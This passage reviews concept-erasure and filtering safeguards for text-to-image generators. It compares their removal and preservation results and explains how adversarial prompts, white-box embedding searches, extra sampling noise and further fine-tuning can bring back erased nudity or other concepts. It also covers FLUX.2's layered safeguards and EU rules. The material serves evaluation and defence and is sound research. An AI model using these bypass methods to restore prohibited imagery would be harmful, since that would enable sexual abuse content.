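BLOCK, from Kumar and colleagues, uses a transcoder, which has the same form as a sparse autoencoder but imitates a layer instead of reconstructing its input. The layer it replaces passes information from the text encoder to the rest of the generator. SD3.5 and Flux also send a summary of the whole prompt through a second route, so they need a second transcoder there. The replacement has the form

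$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $x$ is a token's vector from the text encoder and $\hat{y}$ approximates $y$, the original layer's output. As in SAeUron, 32 features are active at a time. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \tfrac{1}{8}L_{\text{multi-topK}} + \tfrac{1}{32}L_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term measures the difference between $\hat{y}$ and $y$. The second measures the same difference with 128 active features, and the third uses only features that have long been inactive, so that they don't stay unused. Training takes about 11 minutes for the smallest generator and 100 minutes for SD3.5. Each removal then takes about a second or less.

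To remove a concept, BLOCK selects every feature that is active for any token in the concept's name:

$$A_t = \{\, i : z_i(p) \neq 0 \text{ for at least one token } p \text{ of concept } t \,\}$$

Unlike SAeUron, it doesn't check whether these features are also active for other concepts. It then pairs each one with a feature $\pi(i)$ that is active for an empty token, and replaces its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$:

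$$W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)} \leftarrow \frac{z_\varnothing^{(\pi(i))}}{z_t^{(i)} + \varepsilon}\,W_{\text{dec}}^{(\pi(i))}$$

$z_t$ and $z_\varnothing$ are the feature strengths for the concept and for the empty token, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose only two features are active at a time. The token "cat" activates feature 3 with strength 2 and feature 7 with strength 4, while the empty token activates feature 1 with strength 1 and feature 5 with strength 2. With $d_i$ for the original column of feature $i$, BLOCK replaces $d_3$ with $\tfrac{1}{2}d_1$ and $d_7$ with $\tfrac{1}{2}d_5$. The output for "cat" becomes

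$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}d_1 + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{2}d_5 = d_1 + 2d_5$$

which is exactly the output for the empty token. But if "dog" activates feature 3 with strength 3, it loses $3d_3$ and receives $1.5d_1$ instead. BLOCK's effect on the target token is thus easy to predict, while its effect on other words depends on how many features they share with it.

Kumar and colleagues tested BLOCK on four generators with the UnlearnCanvas objects and ten styles. The benchmark's classifier recognized fewer than 7% of the new generators' styles, so they used the vision-language model LLaVA instead. Two people agreed on the style of 89 test images, and LLaVA gave the same answer for 84 of them. The table shows their results converted to recognition rates, which should be low for erased concepts and high for other objects.

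| Generator | Concept | Unmodified | UCE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 | Erased style | 62.1% | 38.2% | 30.4% |
| | Erased object | 94.3% | 15.6% | 32.0% |
| | Other objects | 94.3% | 82.2% | 93.0% |
| Flux | Erased style | 31.8% | 32.6% | 11.4% |
| | Erased object | 95.3% | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| | Other objects | 95.3% | 82.3% | 96.6% |
| Infinity-2B | Erased style | 38.8% | 31.4% | 13.2% |
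| | Erased object | 95.6% | 27.5% | 8.8% |
| | Other objects | 95.6% | 69.3% | 84.5% |
| Infinity-8B | Erased style | 63.2% | 23.3% | 14.6% |
| | Erased object | 96.4% | 24.7% | 9.8% |
| | Other objects | 96.4% | 69.4% | 95.7% |

BLOCK usually removes more than UCE and always preserves other objects better. Its weakest result is on SD3.5, where LLaVA still recognized almost a third of the erased objects and styles. The unmodified model's rates are important for judging style removal. Kumar and colleagues report 67.4% style removal for UCE on Flux, but LLaVA failed to recognize 68.2% of the styles before any edit, so UCE had no measurable effect on them.

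Another experiment links preservation to the quality of the dictionary. Kumar and colleagues trained a transcoder for Infinity-2B with only the first term of the loss. It removed styles about as well as the version trained with the full loss (88.6% against 86.8%), but LLaVA recognized only 59.9% of the objects in the resulting pictures, compared with 90.3% for the full-loss version.

### Sparse structure or isolation?

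SAeUron leaves the generator's weights frozen, and a developer can detach it. BLOCK replaces part of the generator, because Kumar and colleagues want the edit to persist in released files. But both have features that a developer can list, measure and change one at a time. This suggests that how easily a safety mechanism can be interpreted depends more on whether its structure is sparse than on whether it is separate from the generator.

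Detachability alone can't explain why these components can be interpreted. A developer could build SAeUron's autoencoder into the generator as a permanent layer, and every feature would keep its strength and direction. They could also keep the original layer next to BLOCK's transcoder and switch between them, and the transcoder would be no harder to interpret. Neither component has only one job, since both dictionaries cover harmless and unwanted concepts, and only the choice of which features to change is specific to safety.

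BLOCK gives developers features to inspect, but that alone doesn't mean it passes the tests. It acts on the prompt's tokens, so a developer can see which words it affects but not where the picture will change. Kumar and colleagues call its features monosemantic, meaning that each stands for one thing, but they don't test individual features. BLOCK replaces all of a concept's features together, so it can work even if the features aren't monosemantic and nobody knows what any one of them stands for. When Kumar and colleagues paired the concept's features with the empty token's at random, all results for removal and preservation changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

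Kumar and colleagues also compared BLOCK with SAeUron on SD3.5. BLOCK did better on every measure, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. For example, 68.0% of erased objects were no longer recognized with BLOCK, compared with 64.5% with SAeUron. But the two methods also act at different places in the generator, and the comparison covers removal and preservation, not how well people can interpret the features.

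Two experiments would separate isolation from sparsity:

1. Train sparse autoencoders of equal size on SafePatch's internal values and on the matching layers of the original encoder. If having one job makes a module easier to read, SafePatch should need fewer features to represent each safety concept at the same reconstruction accuracy.
2. Give people either sparse features or ordinary directions for the same concepts in the same generator. An ordinary direction could be the average difference between pictures with and without the concept. If people do equally well with both in the three tests at the start of this section, sparsity isn't what makes a mechanism readable.

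### Does a feature carry only its concept?

All of this depends on whether a feature named "cat" responds only to cats. SAeUron's score is a weak test of that because it averages over all other concepts. Suppose a feature makes up 4% of the activity in cat pictures, 4% in dog pictures and none in pictures of the benchmark's 18 other objects. Its average over the 19 objects other than cats is only 0.21%, so its score is 0.038. A feature that responded only to cats would score almost the same, 0.040. Cassano and colleagues describe confusion between dogs and cats as a known weakness of such methods.

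A concept can also spread over many features. Cywiński and Deja's classifier still did much better than guessing when they gave it randomly chosen features instead of the selected ones. For "flowers", Cassano and colleagues found that no SAeUron feature scored above 0.0166 and that the scores were spread over many features. They calculate that tuning SAeUron for one object means testing 210 combinations, from 30 feature counts and 7 multipliers. So many trials would be unnecessary if the features' names made their effects predictable.

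Cywiński and Deja also had GPT-4o describe what activated their features. It described features for "rabbits" as responding to rabbits' faces and ears. But for each feature it saw only pictures showing the target object, so we can't tell from its descriptions whether a rabbit feature also responds to a hare or a donkey.

SAEmnesia tries to give each concept a single feature. It labels the training examples with the objects and styles in their prompts and rewards the assigned feature for responding to its concept. The top score for "flowers" rose to 0.0404. Developers only have to tune the multiplier. Similar concepts still interfere, however, because the training discourages overlap between objects and styles but not between two objects. After Cassano and colleagues removed nine objects, a classifier recognized only 60.9% of what should have remained, although this was better than SAeUron's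 48.4%. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) instead lets a concept use several features but trains the patterns for different concepts to be distinct.

Results for unfamiliar concepts also suggest that features are shared. Cywiński and Deja trained an autoencoder on half of the benchmark's styles. When they erased a style the autoencoder had seen, the classifier still recognized 99.2% of the other styles, compared with 67.4% when they erased an unseen one. BLOCK's figures in a similar test were 69.6% and 51.0%. An unfamiliar style has no feature of its own, so it has to be represented by features that belong partly to other styles.

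A better test would start from the feature instead of the concept. Researchers would search a large, varied set of pictures for those that activate the feature most strongly, and count how many show the named concept. They would also count how often the concept appears without activating the feature. They would then switch the feature off and measure the effect on the most closely related concepts.

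For nudity, SAEmnesia uses two features, which Cassano and colleagues found with the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman". NudeNet detected 9 exposed body parts on I2P with SAEmnesia, compared with 18 with SAeUron. The features may represent nudity or bare skin in general. If they represent bare skin, suppressing them would also affect images of swimmers, wrestlers and newborn babies.

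## Testing against adversarial prompts

Most of the results so far come from prompts not designed to defeat a particular safety mechanism. But someone who wants prohibited pictures can keep trying prompts until one works. Researchers simulate this with adversarial prompts and report the attack success rate, usually the share of prompts that produce an unsafe picture.

The attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the testers make. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success is 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred. A low rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers report how many attempts they made.

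### What the testers know

Testers with query access can only send prompts and look at the results, as customers of a hosted service do. Testers with access to the weights can also run the model themselves, read its internal values and calculate which inputs bring a concept back. Researchers often call the first kind of access black-box and the second white-box.

In an adaptive test, the testers design the attack using what they know about the safety mechanism. They don't necessarily need the weights, since they can also learn from how a protected service responds. Many testers instead reuse prompts that earlier attacks found on an unprotected generator, and these prompts can't exploit a weakness specific to the mechanism being tested.

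Ahn and Jung tested DES, their edit to the text encoder, with published adversarial prompts and with attacks that use the model's weights. On average, the published prompts succeeded in producing nudity 0.52% of the time, and the attacks that use the weights succeeded 6.47% of the time.

The tests described as adaptive don't adapt equally to every method. In two of the four white-box tests, the results for UCE and ESD are identical to those for the published prompts. The attacks in those two tests probably use only the text encoder, which UCE and ESD leave unchanged. If so, access to the edited weights would not have changed the prompts.

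### SafePatch's results

Meng and colleagues assumed an attacker with only query access. They used two published attacks, SneakyPrompt and Ring-A-Bell, with separate Ring-A-Bell prompts for violence and nudity. The table shows the share of pictures that their classifiers flagged as unsafe. InterpretDiffusion, like SLD, is a form of inference-time guidance.

| Method | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell, violence | Ring-A-Bell, nudity |
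|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 96% | 81% |
| SLD | 3% | 70% | 82% |
| InterpretDiffusion | 30% | 90% | 80% |
| ESD | 36% | 86% | 21% |
| SafeGen | 57% | 91% | 24% |
| SafePatch | 9% | 24% | 6% |

SLD scored better than SafePatch on SneakyPrompt, although Meng and colleagues write that SafePatch markedly outperformed the competing defenses. They inspected SafePatch's images themselves and found none unsafe, but they report no such inspection for the other methods. SafePatch's corrected rate of 0% therefore can't be compared with SLD's uncorrected 3%.

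The paper doesn't give the number of prompts either. If each method were tested on 100 pictures, the difference between 9% and 3% would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. Zero unsafe pictures out of 100 would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

SafePatch's lead on Ring-A-Bell is too large to dismiss as classifier error. But almost a quarter of the images produced with SafePatch for the violent prompts were still flagged, and Meng and colleagues do not report having people check the flagged images.

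The violence comparison is also partly unfair. SafeGen targets sexual content, and ESD's much weaker result for violence again suggests that Meng and colleagues trained it on nudity alone. SLD also targets violence, so its 70% is a fairer comparison.

The table also leaves out the methods designed to resist attacks, such as AdvUnlearn, STEREO and Receler. SafePatch beat older or less robust methods on Ring-A-Bell, but the experiment can't show whether it is more robust than the most robust weight-editing methods.

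Meng and colleagues report no test using attacks adapted to SafePatch. Such a test should include the source of the safety instruction, but the paper doesn't explain what that source is. If a language model writes the instruction from the prompt, a prompt that misleads the language model could also defeat SafePatch, despite the paper's claim that SafePatch doesn't rely on analyzing the wording of prompts.

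### Different results for the same attacks

Ahn and Jung also tested SLD and ESD with prompts from SneakyPrompt and Ring-A-Bell. Their results for nudity differ greatly from those of Meng and colleagues:

| Attack | Researchers | No protection | SLD | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Meng and colleagues | 55% | 3% | 36% |
| SneakyPrompt | Ahn and Jung | 45.16% | 27.42% | 0.81% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Meng and colleagues | 81% | 82% | 21% |
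| Ring-A-Bell | Ahn and Jung | 98.13% | 97.20% | 26.17% |

The ranking of SLD and ESD reverses on SneakyPrompt. The reversal is probably not due to chance, because Ahn and Jung's percentages fit a set of 124 prompts, so 0.81% would be one picture and 27.42% would be 34.

Several differences between the experiments could have contributed to the different results. Ahn and Jung used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and counted only what NudeNet detected, while Meng and colleagues used version 1.4 and both NudeNet and Q16. Ahn and Jung ran SLD at its strong setting, but Meng and colleagues don't specify which setting they used. The two teams may also have used different prompts from the same attack. Whatever the reason, SafePatch's 9% can't be ranked against another paper's result for SneakyPrompt. Both teams found that SLD gives almost no protection against Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts.

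Ahn and Jung also tested text filters. Across four sets of adversarial prompts, an average of 40.18% got past Microsoft's content moderation service and 30.32% got past OpenAI's. GuardT2I, a filter designed for image prompts, missed only 5.86%. These figures count prompts that got through, some of which might have produced harmless images. The comparison also doesn't include wrongful refusals, so a filter could score well by being too strict. Deployed image services have several layers of checks, but these checks can fail too, as Mindgard's results with ChatGPT showed.

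### Searching for an erased concept

Access to the weights allows much more thorough tests. Lu and colleagues compared seven erasure methods. When they searched for new text embeddings, the erased concept came back in 71.2% of pictures for UCE but only 6.3% for STEREO. They also searched for new prompts and ran two tests that needed no search for inputs. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased concept in each test.

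| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched prompt | Extra noise | Finished after 10 steps by the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 21.9% | 62.1% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 30.7% | 54.8% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 13.0% | 45.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 27.7% | 36.9% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 21.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% | 3.2% |

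All seven methods look successful with ordinary prompts, but they differ widely on the other tests, and their ranking depends on the test. For example, RECE resisted prompts found by search well, but embeddings found by search recovered the concept in 58.2% of pictures.

That gap exists partly because a prompt has to be made of existing tokens, while an embedding can be any list of numbers. The prompt result is more relevant to a hosted service that accepts only text, because its users can't enter embeddings. To reduce the computation needed, Lu and colleagues also limited the prompt search to 30 prompts per concept, compared with 100 in the other experiments. A longer prompt search might have recovered more.

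The extra-noise test kept the prompt the same but added more randomness during denoising, so the edited model covered a wider range of possible pictures. For each prompt, the researchers generated 24 pictures and used CLIP to choose the one most like the erased concept. This is a harder test than a single attempt because if each picture had a 2% chance of showing the concept, at least one of 24 would show it 38% of the time.

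However, the larger number of attempts doesn't explain everything. Lu and colleagues also tried two common sampling procedures with less added randomness, and the classifier recognized the concept in 13–21% of pictures from UCE and the two versions of ESD. They conclude on their project page that these models still encode the concept and only weakly steer away from it. A developer who tests an edited model with one sampler could miss a failure that appears with another.

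The embedding search is less conclusive evidence that a model retains a concept. The search uses pictures of the concept to find a new embedding, so the embedding can itself carry information about what to draw. Researchers could check this by running the same search on a model trained without the concept. If that model also produced the concept, the search would have supplied part of it.

### The published version

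Lu and colleagues published the final paper at NeurIPS 2025. Its abstract adds a test called classifier guidance and no longer mentions the tension between side effects and robustness that the preprint emphasized. In the new test, a small classifier estimates at each denoising step whether the partly formed image contains the erased concept and steers the image toward that concept.

A summary of the final paper on the website Paper Notes gives the same figures as the preprint for embeddings and unrelated concepts. It also reports that when Lu and colleagues combined classifier guidance with extra noise, they recovered the erased concept in 75.6% of pictures for UCE, 73.3% for ESD-x, 20.3% for STEREO and 4.1% for gradient ascent.

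STEREO's 6.3% in the embedding test is thus not an upper limit on recovery. The classifier adds outside information about the concept, but the low rate for gradient ascent suggests that this information alone usually isn't enough to produce an image of it.

### Starting from part of a picture

An attacker may also supply an image. To test this, Lu and colleagues covered the center of images showing an erased concept and had the edited models fill in the covered part. The classifier recognized the concept in 61.7–69.1% of the completed images, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model.

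At first sight, every erasure method failed this test. But the covered square made up only about 19% of each picture, and the classifier looked at the whole picture, including the part that the model hadn't drawn. Lu and colleagues also calculated CLIP scores for the filled-in area alone, which are more informative:

| Method | CLIP score inside the covered area |
|---|---|
| None | 29.5 |
| UCE | 26.9 |
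| ESD-x | 26.8 |
| RECE | 26.3 |
| Task vector | 25.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.8 |
| ESD-u | 23.9 |
| STEREO | 22.7 |

All the methods reduced the resemblance to the concept. ESD-u reduced it more than gradient ascent did, but the embedding search recovered the concept far more often from ESD-u, so a single test is not enough to rank the methods.

The test in which the original model starts the picture is useful for finding out what the edited model can still draw, but it isn't a realistic attack, because someone who has the original model can use it to finish the picture too.

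Uploaded pictures are a more practical concern. When Ahn and Jung attacked an image-editing version of Stable Diffusion, 58.20% of the outputs from the unprotected model contained nudity, compared with 22.13% with AdvUnlearn and 20.08% with DES. NudeNet flagged 15.57% of the uploaded pictures before any editing, so the model with DES added little nudity on average. The highest rate with DES was 26.23%, when the attackers had the weights and could alter both the text and the picture. The percentages are consistent with a test of 61 pictures, which would be too small to establish that DES is better than AdvUnlearn.

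### What robustness costs

In Lu and colleagues' comparison, the more robust methods tended to damage other concepts more. Classification accuracy on unrelated concepts was 75.0% for UCE but 52.8% for STEREO.

However, a developer may be able to gain robustness without losing much quality, depending on the method. The embedding search recovered the concept about as rarely from STEREO as from the task vector method, yet the task vector method was 60.4% accurate on unrelated concepts. ESD-u was much harder to attack with embeddings than RECE, and its accuracy on unrelated concepts was only 1.3 percentage points lower.

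Ahn and Jung's results for nudity show the same thing. In the table, the published-prompt column averages results over four prompt sets, and the adaptive column gives the result for the strongest of the four white-box attacks. FID and CLIP score are computed on images generated from harmless COCO captions.

| Method | Published prompts | Adaptive attack | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.04% | 95.78% | 16.57 | 26.46 |
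| SLD, strong | 61.58% | – | 31.38 | 24.61 |
| UCE | 23.59% | 67.61% | 16.99 | 26.16 |
| ESD | 15.40% | 60.56% | 17.75 | 25.30 |
| SalUn | 3.02% | 24.65% | 21.14 | 24.78 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.44% | 19.72% | 18.94 | 23.82 |
| DES | 0.52% | 18.31% | 15.44 | 25.52 |

SLD had poor robustness and poor image quality in this test, even though it leaves all the weights frozen. DES resisted the attacks at least as well as AdvUnlearn and had better scores on harmless captions. It still lowered the CLIP score by 0.94 compared with the unprotected model, and FID alone would not have shown this loss because it improved. As with SafePatch, it is hard to tell from these averages how harmless concepts close to nudity were affected.

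The strongest adaptive attack still succeeded 18.31% of the time against DES, about 35 times the average rate for published prompts. A developer who releases model files should therefore give more weight to the adaptive result. DES did only slightly better than AdvUnlearn against this attack. The percentages fit a set of 142 prompts, so the attack would have succeeded on 26 prompts with DES and 28 with AdvUnlearn.

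A weak attack can also make a defense look strong. Another of Ahn and Jung's white-box attacks succeeded against AdvUnlearn only 6.15% of the time, whereas *BARRIER* reported 66.31% for an attack that learns a new embedding. But Ahn and Jung's attack succeeded only 35.13% of the time even without protection, so its low success rate against AdvUnlearn is poor evidence that AdvUnlearn resists this kind of attack.

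Farashah and colleagues, who developed the competing method TEA, also found DES robust on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA resisted attacks much better than DES but reduced image quality more.

DES may also be less robust on Flux than on older generators. Attacks on Flux with DES succeeded 8.86% of the time on average according to Ahn and Jung's table, or 9.47% according to their abstract, compared with 56.38% without protection. When they trained DES for broader categories of harm on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID rose to 19.10 and the CLIP score fell to 24.90, so the better quality scores in the table apply only to the version for sexual content.

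In Flux, BLOCK removed most of the objects it was meant to erase and preserved the others well, but those results came from ordinary prompts. UCE and ESD also look effective on ordinary prompts in Lu and colleagues' test. An adaptive test of BLOCK should check whether prompts can still produce an erased concept by describing it in words that activate different features than its name does.

### A protocol for testing robustness

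A developer who wants to compare SafePatch with weight editing could use the following procedure:

1. Define the attacker's access and budget before testing. The budget should cover the number of prompts, the pictures per prompt, the search steps and the computing time. Every method gets the same budget, and the report gives the success rate for a single attempt as well as for the full budget. Otherwise, one method might face 24 attempts and another only one.

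2. Keep some prompts hidden until the mechanism is finished. These should include attacks that the developer never used in training or tuning, because prompts from the same attack may share a pattern that the mechanism has learned. The developer should also remove near-duplicates of the training prompts. This matters for SafePatch, whose training prompts come from the same website as I2P.

3. Have an independent team attack the complete system. The team should know how the mechanism works and search for new inputs against the protected version. For SafePatch, the system includes whatever writes the safety instruction. The team should run the same attack on the unprotected model to confirm that it works, and on a model that never learned the concept to check that the attack doesn't supply the concept itself.

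4. Ask people to judge every method's pictures blind, as in the image-quality test. They should check a random sample of the pictures that the classifiers accepted as well as those they flagged, since reviewing only the flagged pictures would correct false alarms but not missed harm. Pictures that have collapsed into noise need a separate category, as in Kil and colleagues' evaluation.

5. Report image quality for exactly the same version and settings. A developer shouldn't combine the attack results of a strong setting with the quality scores of a weak one.

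6. Calculate an uncertainty interval for every rate. For a success rate $\hat{p}$ over $n$ independent prompts, one common choice is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z = 1.96$, this gives a 95% interval. If the strongest attack on DES succeeded for 26 of 142 prompts, the interval runs from about 13% to 25%. For AdvUnlearn, with 28 successes, it runs from 14% to 27%. The intervals overlap almost completely, so this test can't rank the two methods.

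Repeating an experiment with different random seeds measures how much the pictures vary, but a different choice of prompts could change the result much more. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2025) repeated its tests on sexual and other unsafe content five times and found standard deviations below 3 percentage points, which don't include the effect of choosing different prompts. Ten pictures from each of 142 prompts don't count as 1,420 independent tests, because pictures from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. A developer can account for this by repeatedly drawing random samples of prompts, each with all its pictures, and measuring how much the success rate changes.

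## Choosing for a hosted service and for released weights

A developer's choice of safety mechanism depends on who controls the running system as well as on test results. The operator of a hosted service runs the generator on its own servers, so it can apply a filter or a correction module to every request. Someone who downloads a model decides which parts of the software to run and can leave both out.

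### What a host can do

A host can combine several mechanisms, as OpenAI does, and change one without modifying the generator. If users discover a type of prompt that gets past the filters, the host can add a check that every later request must pass. If the new check blocks too many harmless requests, the host can switch it off.

A host can also set different rules for different customers. Black Forest Labs' model card *FLUX.2-dev* describes a hosted version of the generator in which developers can adjust some filters, such as the one for gore. A studio that makes horror games could relax that filter while a children's publisher kept it strict. With weight editing, the host would need a separate copy of the generator for each set of rules.

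Updating an edited model is harder because each edit produces a new model that needs testing. Repeated edits can also make the results worse. Kumar and colleagues removed up to ten styles one after another and combined removal and preservation into a single score. The score fell sharply for UCE but only gradually for BLOCK, their own method.

However, weight editing needs less computation per picture. In the same paper, UCE added no time per picture, while BLOCK added 0.43 seconds on Flux and 0.60 seconds on Stable Diffusion 3.5. For a service that makes a million pictures a day with Flux, one at a time, BLOCK would add about 119 hours of computing time a day. SafePatch would add time too, but its developers don't report how much.

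Users of a hosted service never receive the model files, so the host doesn't need a mechanism that resists tampering with those files. It can choose whichever combination of mechanisms catches the most violations for an acceptable number of mistakes, and replace it when something better appears.

### The case for changing the released model

When a developer publishes the files, persistence becomes much more important. Kumar and colleagues argue that this favors changes to the generator itself:

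1. A filter, a guidance rule or a correction module is an addition to a generator that already works without it.
2. BLOCK takes the place of a layer that the generator needs. Deleting it would leave the generator without a working connection to the prompt.
3. Putting back the original text encoder, which would undo an edit like DES, has no effect on BLOCK, because BLOCK's layer comes after the encoder.

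The argument is right about the simplest way to lose a safety mechanism, which is to run the model without it. A developer who publishes a frozen generator with SafePatch has to trust every user to keep SafePatch switched on, whereas publishing a model edited with BLOCK doesn't require that trust.

Kumar and colleagues call BLOCK "non-removable", which is too strong. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Infinity, whose unmodified files are already public, so anyone who wants the missing concepts can use those files instead. A persistent edit prevents this only if the developer makes it before the first release and never publishes the original.

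Even then, a user with the files can train the model further. Kumar and colleagues' main robustness experiments don't cover this, because they use adversarial prompts, which don't change the model. The table shows how often two of these attacks succeeded. P4D, like Ring-A-Bell, is a published method for finding adversarial prompts.

| Generator and attack | Unmodified | UCE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|
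| Stable Diffusion 3.5, Ring-A-Bell | 58.08% | 43.44% | 25.21% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, P4D | 67.34% | 41.15% | 35.61% |
| Flux, Ring-A-Bell | 28.43% | 24.45% | 15.62% |

BLOCK did better than UCE in all three tests, but between a quarter and more than a third of the attacks on Stable Diffusion 3.5 still succeeded. A host could catch some of the resulting pictures with a filter, while the developer of an open model has to rely on users to install one.

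### Whether erased concepts return after further training

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested whether further training brings erased concepts back. They edited the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two methods, ESD and UCE. With each method, they erased five artists' styles and ten kinds of objects, including churches, golf balls and garbage trucks. They then trained the edited models further, either on a small set of example pictures of the erased concept or by reversing the aim of ESD's training. They used an image classifier to measure how often the resulting pictures showed the erased object.

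| Erasure method | Before erasure | After erasure | Further training with example pictures | Further training with ESD's aim reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88% | 0.48% | 46.98% | 76.68% |
| UCE | 74.88% | 11.24% | 58.25% | 48.80% |

ESD appeared to erase the objects almost perfectly before the further training, but afterward they were as recognizable as in the original model. UCE's objects came back less completely on average, although a few were recognized more often than in the original model. In a timing test with a single object, both kinds of training took less than seven minutes on one high-end consumer graphics card. Erasure by these two methods is therefore a modest obstacle to someone who wants to restore the objects.

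The results don't prove Liu and Zhang's conclusion that the edited models still contained the concepts. The example pictures may have supplied part of what the models recovered, as they may in searches for text embeddings. The experiment needed a comparison with a model that had never learned the object. If that model took as long to learn the object as the edited model took to relearn it, the erasure would have been as thorough as leaving the object out of the original training data.

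The other kind of training has a similar problem. The paper's formula seems to take its target from the original model, while the text describes using signals from the edited one. If the target came from the original, the training could have copied the missing knowledge back, and the result would be weak evidence about a model whose original version stays private.

The figures for styles are harder to trust. Liu and Zhang calculated them from CLIP similarity, and two of the averages for UCE don't match the individual values. For Caravaggio, the unmodified model scored 0.226, the model edited with ESD scored 0.099, and further training with example pictures raised the score to 0.971. A score more than four times the original suggests that the model had memorized its examples or that the measurement was faulty.

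The study also didn't test STEREO or gradient ascent. Both resisted other ways of recovering a concept better than ESD and UCE did, and they might resist further training better too. The study didn't test BLOCK either, so how well its erasure survives retraining is unknown.

Persistence is best measured by how much data, computation and skill someone needs to restore the concept. Even a few minutes of training will deter people who only want to type a prompt, but it won't deter a hobbyist who already trains models, and one such person can share the restored model with everyone else.

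### FLUX.2: several layers in an open release

Black Forest Labs, the company that develops Flux, doesn't rely on a single mechanism for its FLUX.2 models. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), published in February, describes safeguards at four stages:

1. **Before training**, the company removes several categories of nude and pornographic pictures from the data, as well as known child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a nonprofit that works against online abuse, helps it to identify the latter.
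2. **After training**, it fine-tunes the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts. This covers both pictures made from a prompt and edits of uploaded pictures.
3. **In use**, its hosted service filters requests and results. For its most capable open models, the license requires whoever runs them to use filters, and the company supplies some.
4. **After release**, it looks for misuse and asks websites to take down offending versions of its models.

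Filtering the training data and fine-tuning affect the released weights, so every user receives their effects. Safety filters are separate software that users can leave out, so the developer has to rely on the license to require them. According to the FLUX.2-dev model card, users of this 32-billion-parameter model must run a filter or have people review the images, and the company may check known operators at random. These terms give businesses a good reason to comply, but they won't stop an anonymous user from running the model unfiltered on a home computer.

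Black Forest Labs' five open FLUX.2 models don't all have the same license. Two of them, both with 4 billion parameters, use Apache 2.0, a standard software license that permits commercial use and doesn't require filters. These small models are also among the easiest to run on an ordinary computer, so preventing misuse depends more on the safeguards in their weights.

Black Forest Labs commissioned the company Cinder to test the models before each release. Cinder used nearly 4,000 prompts in all, some with text alone and some with uploaded pictures. It tried, both openly and in disguised ways, to obtain intimate pictures of identifiable people or child sexual abuse material. Human reviewers judged the results and noted how a model had avoided a violation, for example by ignoring the request or cropping the picture.

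Black Forest Labs reports that its five FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. It also reports that fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77–98% compared with earlier versions of the same models.

The human reviewers make this better evidence than many of the automated tests in research papers, and the reduction is large. But there are several reasons for caution:

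- Black Forest Labs paid for the tests, instructed Cinder to include the competing models and published the results itself.
- It used Cinder's findings on early versions to improve the later ones. The other developers had no such opportunity, so FLUX.2 may have been better prepared for this particular style of attack.
- It presents the failure rates relative to the worst model tested, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. A tenfold advantage could mean 5% instead of 50%, or 0.1% instead of 1%.
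- Some models in the comparison can only make pictures from text, so they didn't face the attacks with uploaded pictures.
- The account has no figures for damage to harmless pictures, such as medical illustrations or paintings of nudes.

Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the tests also didn't measure the effect of training the models further. The company expects its safeguards to be harder to remove than those of other models, which is plausible because filtering the data should leave less of the concept to recover. But Liu and Zhang's results show why this needs testing. Further training is a normal use of an open model. The page for FLUX.2-dev lists 65 adapters and 26 fine-tuned versions made by its users, and there is no reason to think most of them are harmful.

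Further tests by Cinder suggested that ordinary moderation in deployment could eliminate nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities. Black Forest Labs gives no numbers for this either, but the claim suggests that even a developer of open models expects filters to handle those vulnerabilities.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to the EU's AI Act. They apply from December 2, 2026, and cover AI systems that generate or manipulate:

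- realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of an identifiable person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent
- child sexual abuse material, unless a defense applies under national law, for example for a criminal investigation or for testing whether a system complies

A provider, meaning whoever places a system on the market or puts it into service, breaks the prohibition in two cases. The first is when the system's intended purpose is to produce such material. The second is when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent that outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and the provider must also correct misuse that it observes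 or learns about from others.

The law therefore doesn't ban every generator that could produce a prohibited picture, and it doesn't require a particular mechanism. The recital that explains the prohibition lists cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and results, restricting use and detecting abuse as examples. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A developer could presumably also rely on concept erasure or a correction module, but would need evidence that it works. An average quality score or a test with ordinary prompts would not be enough.

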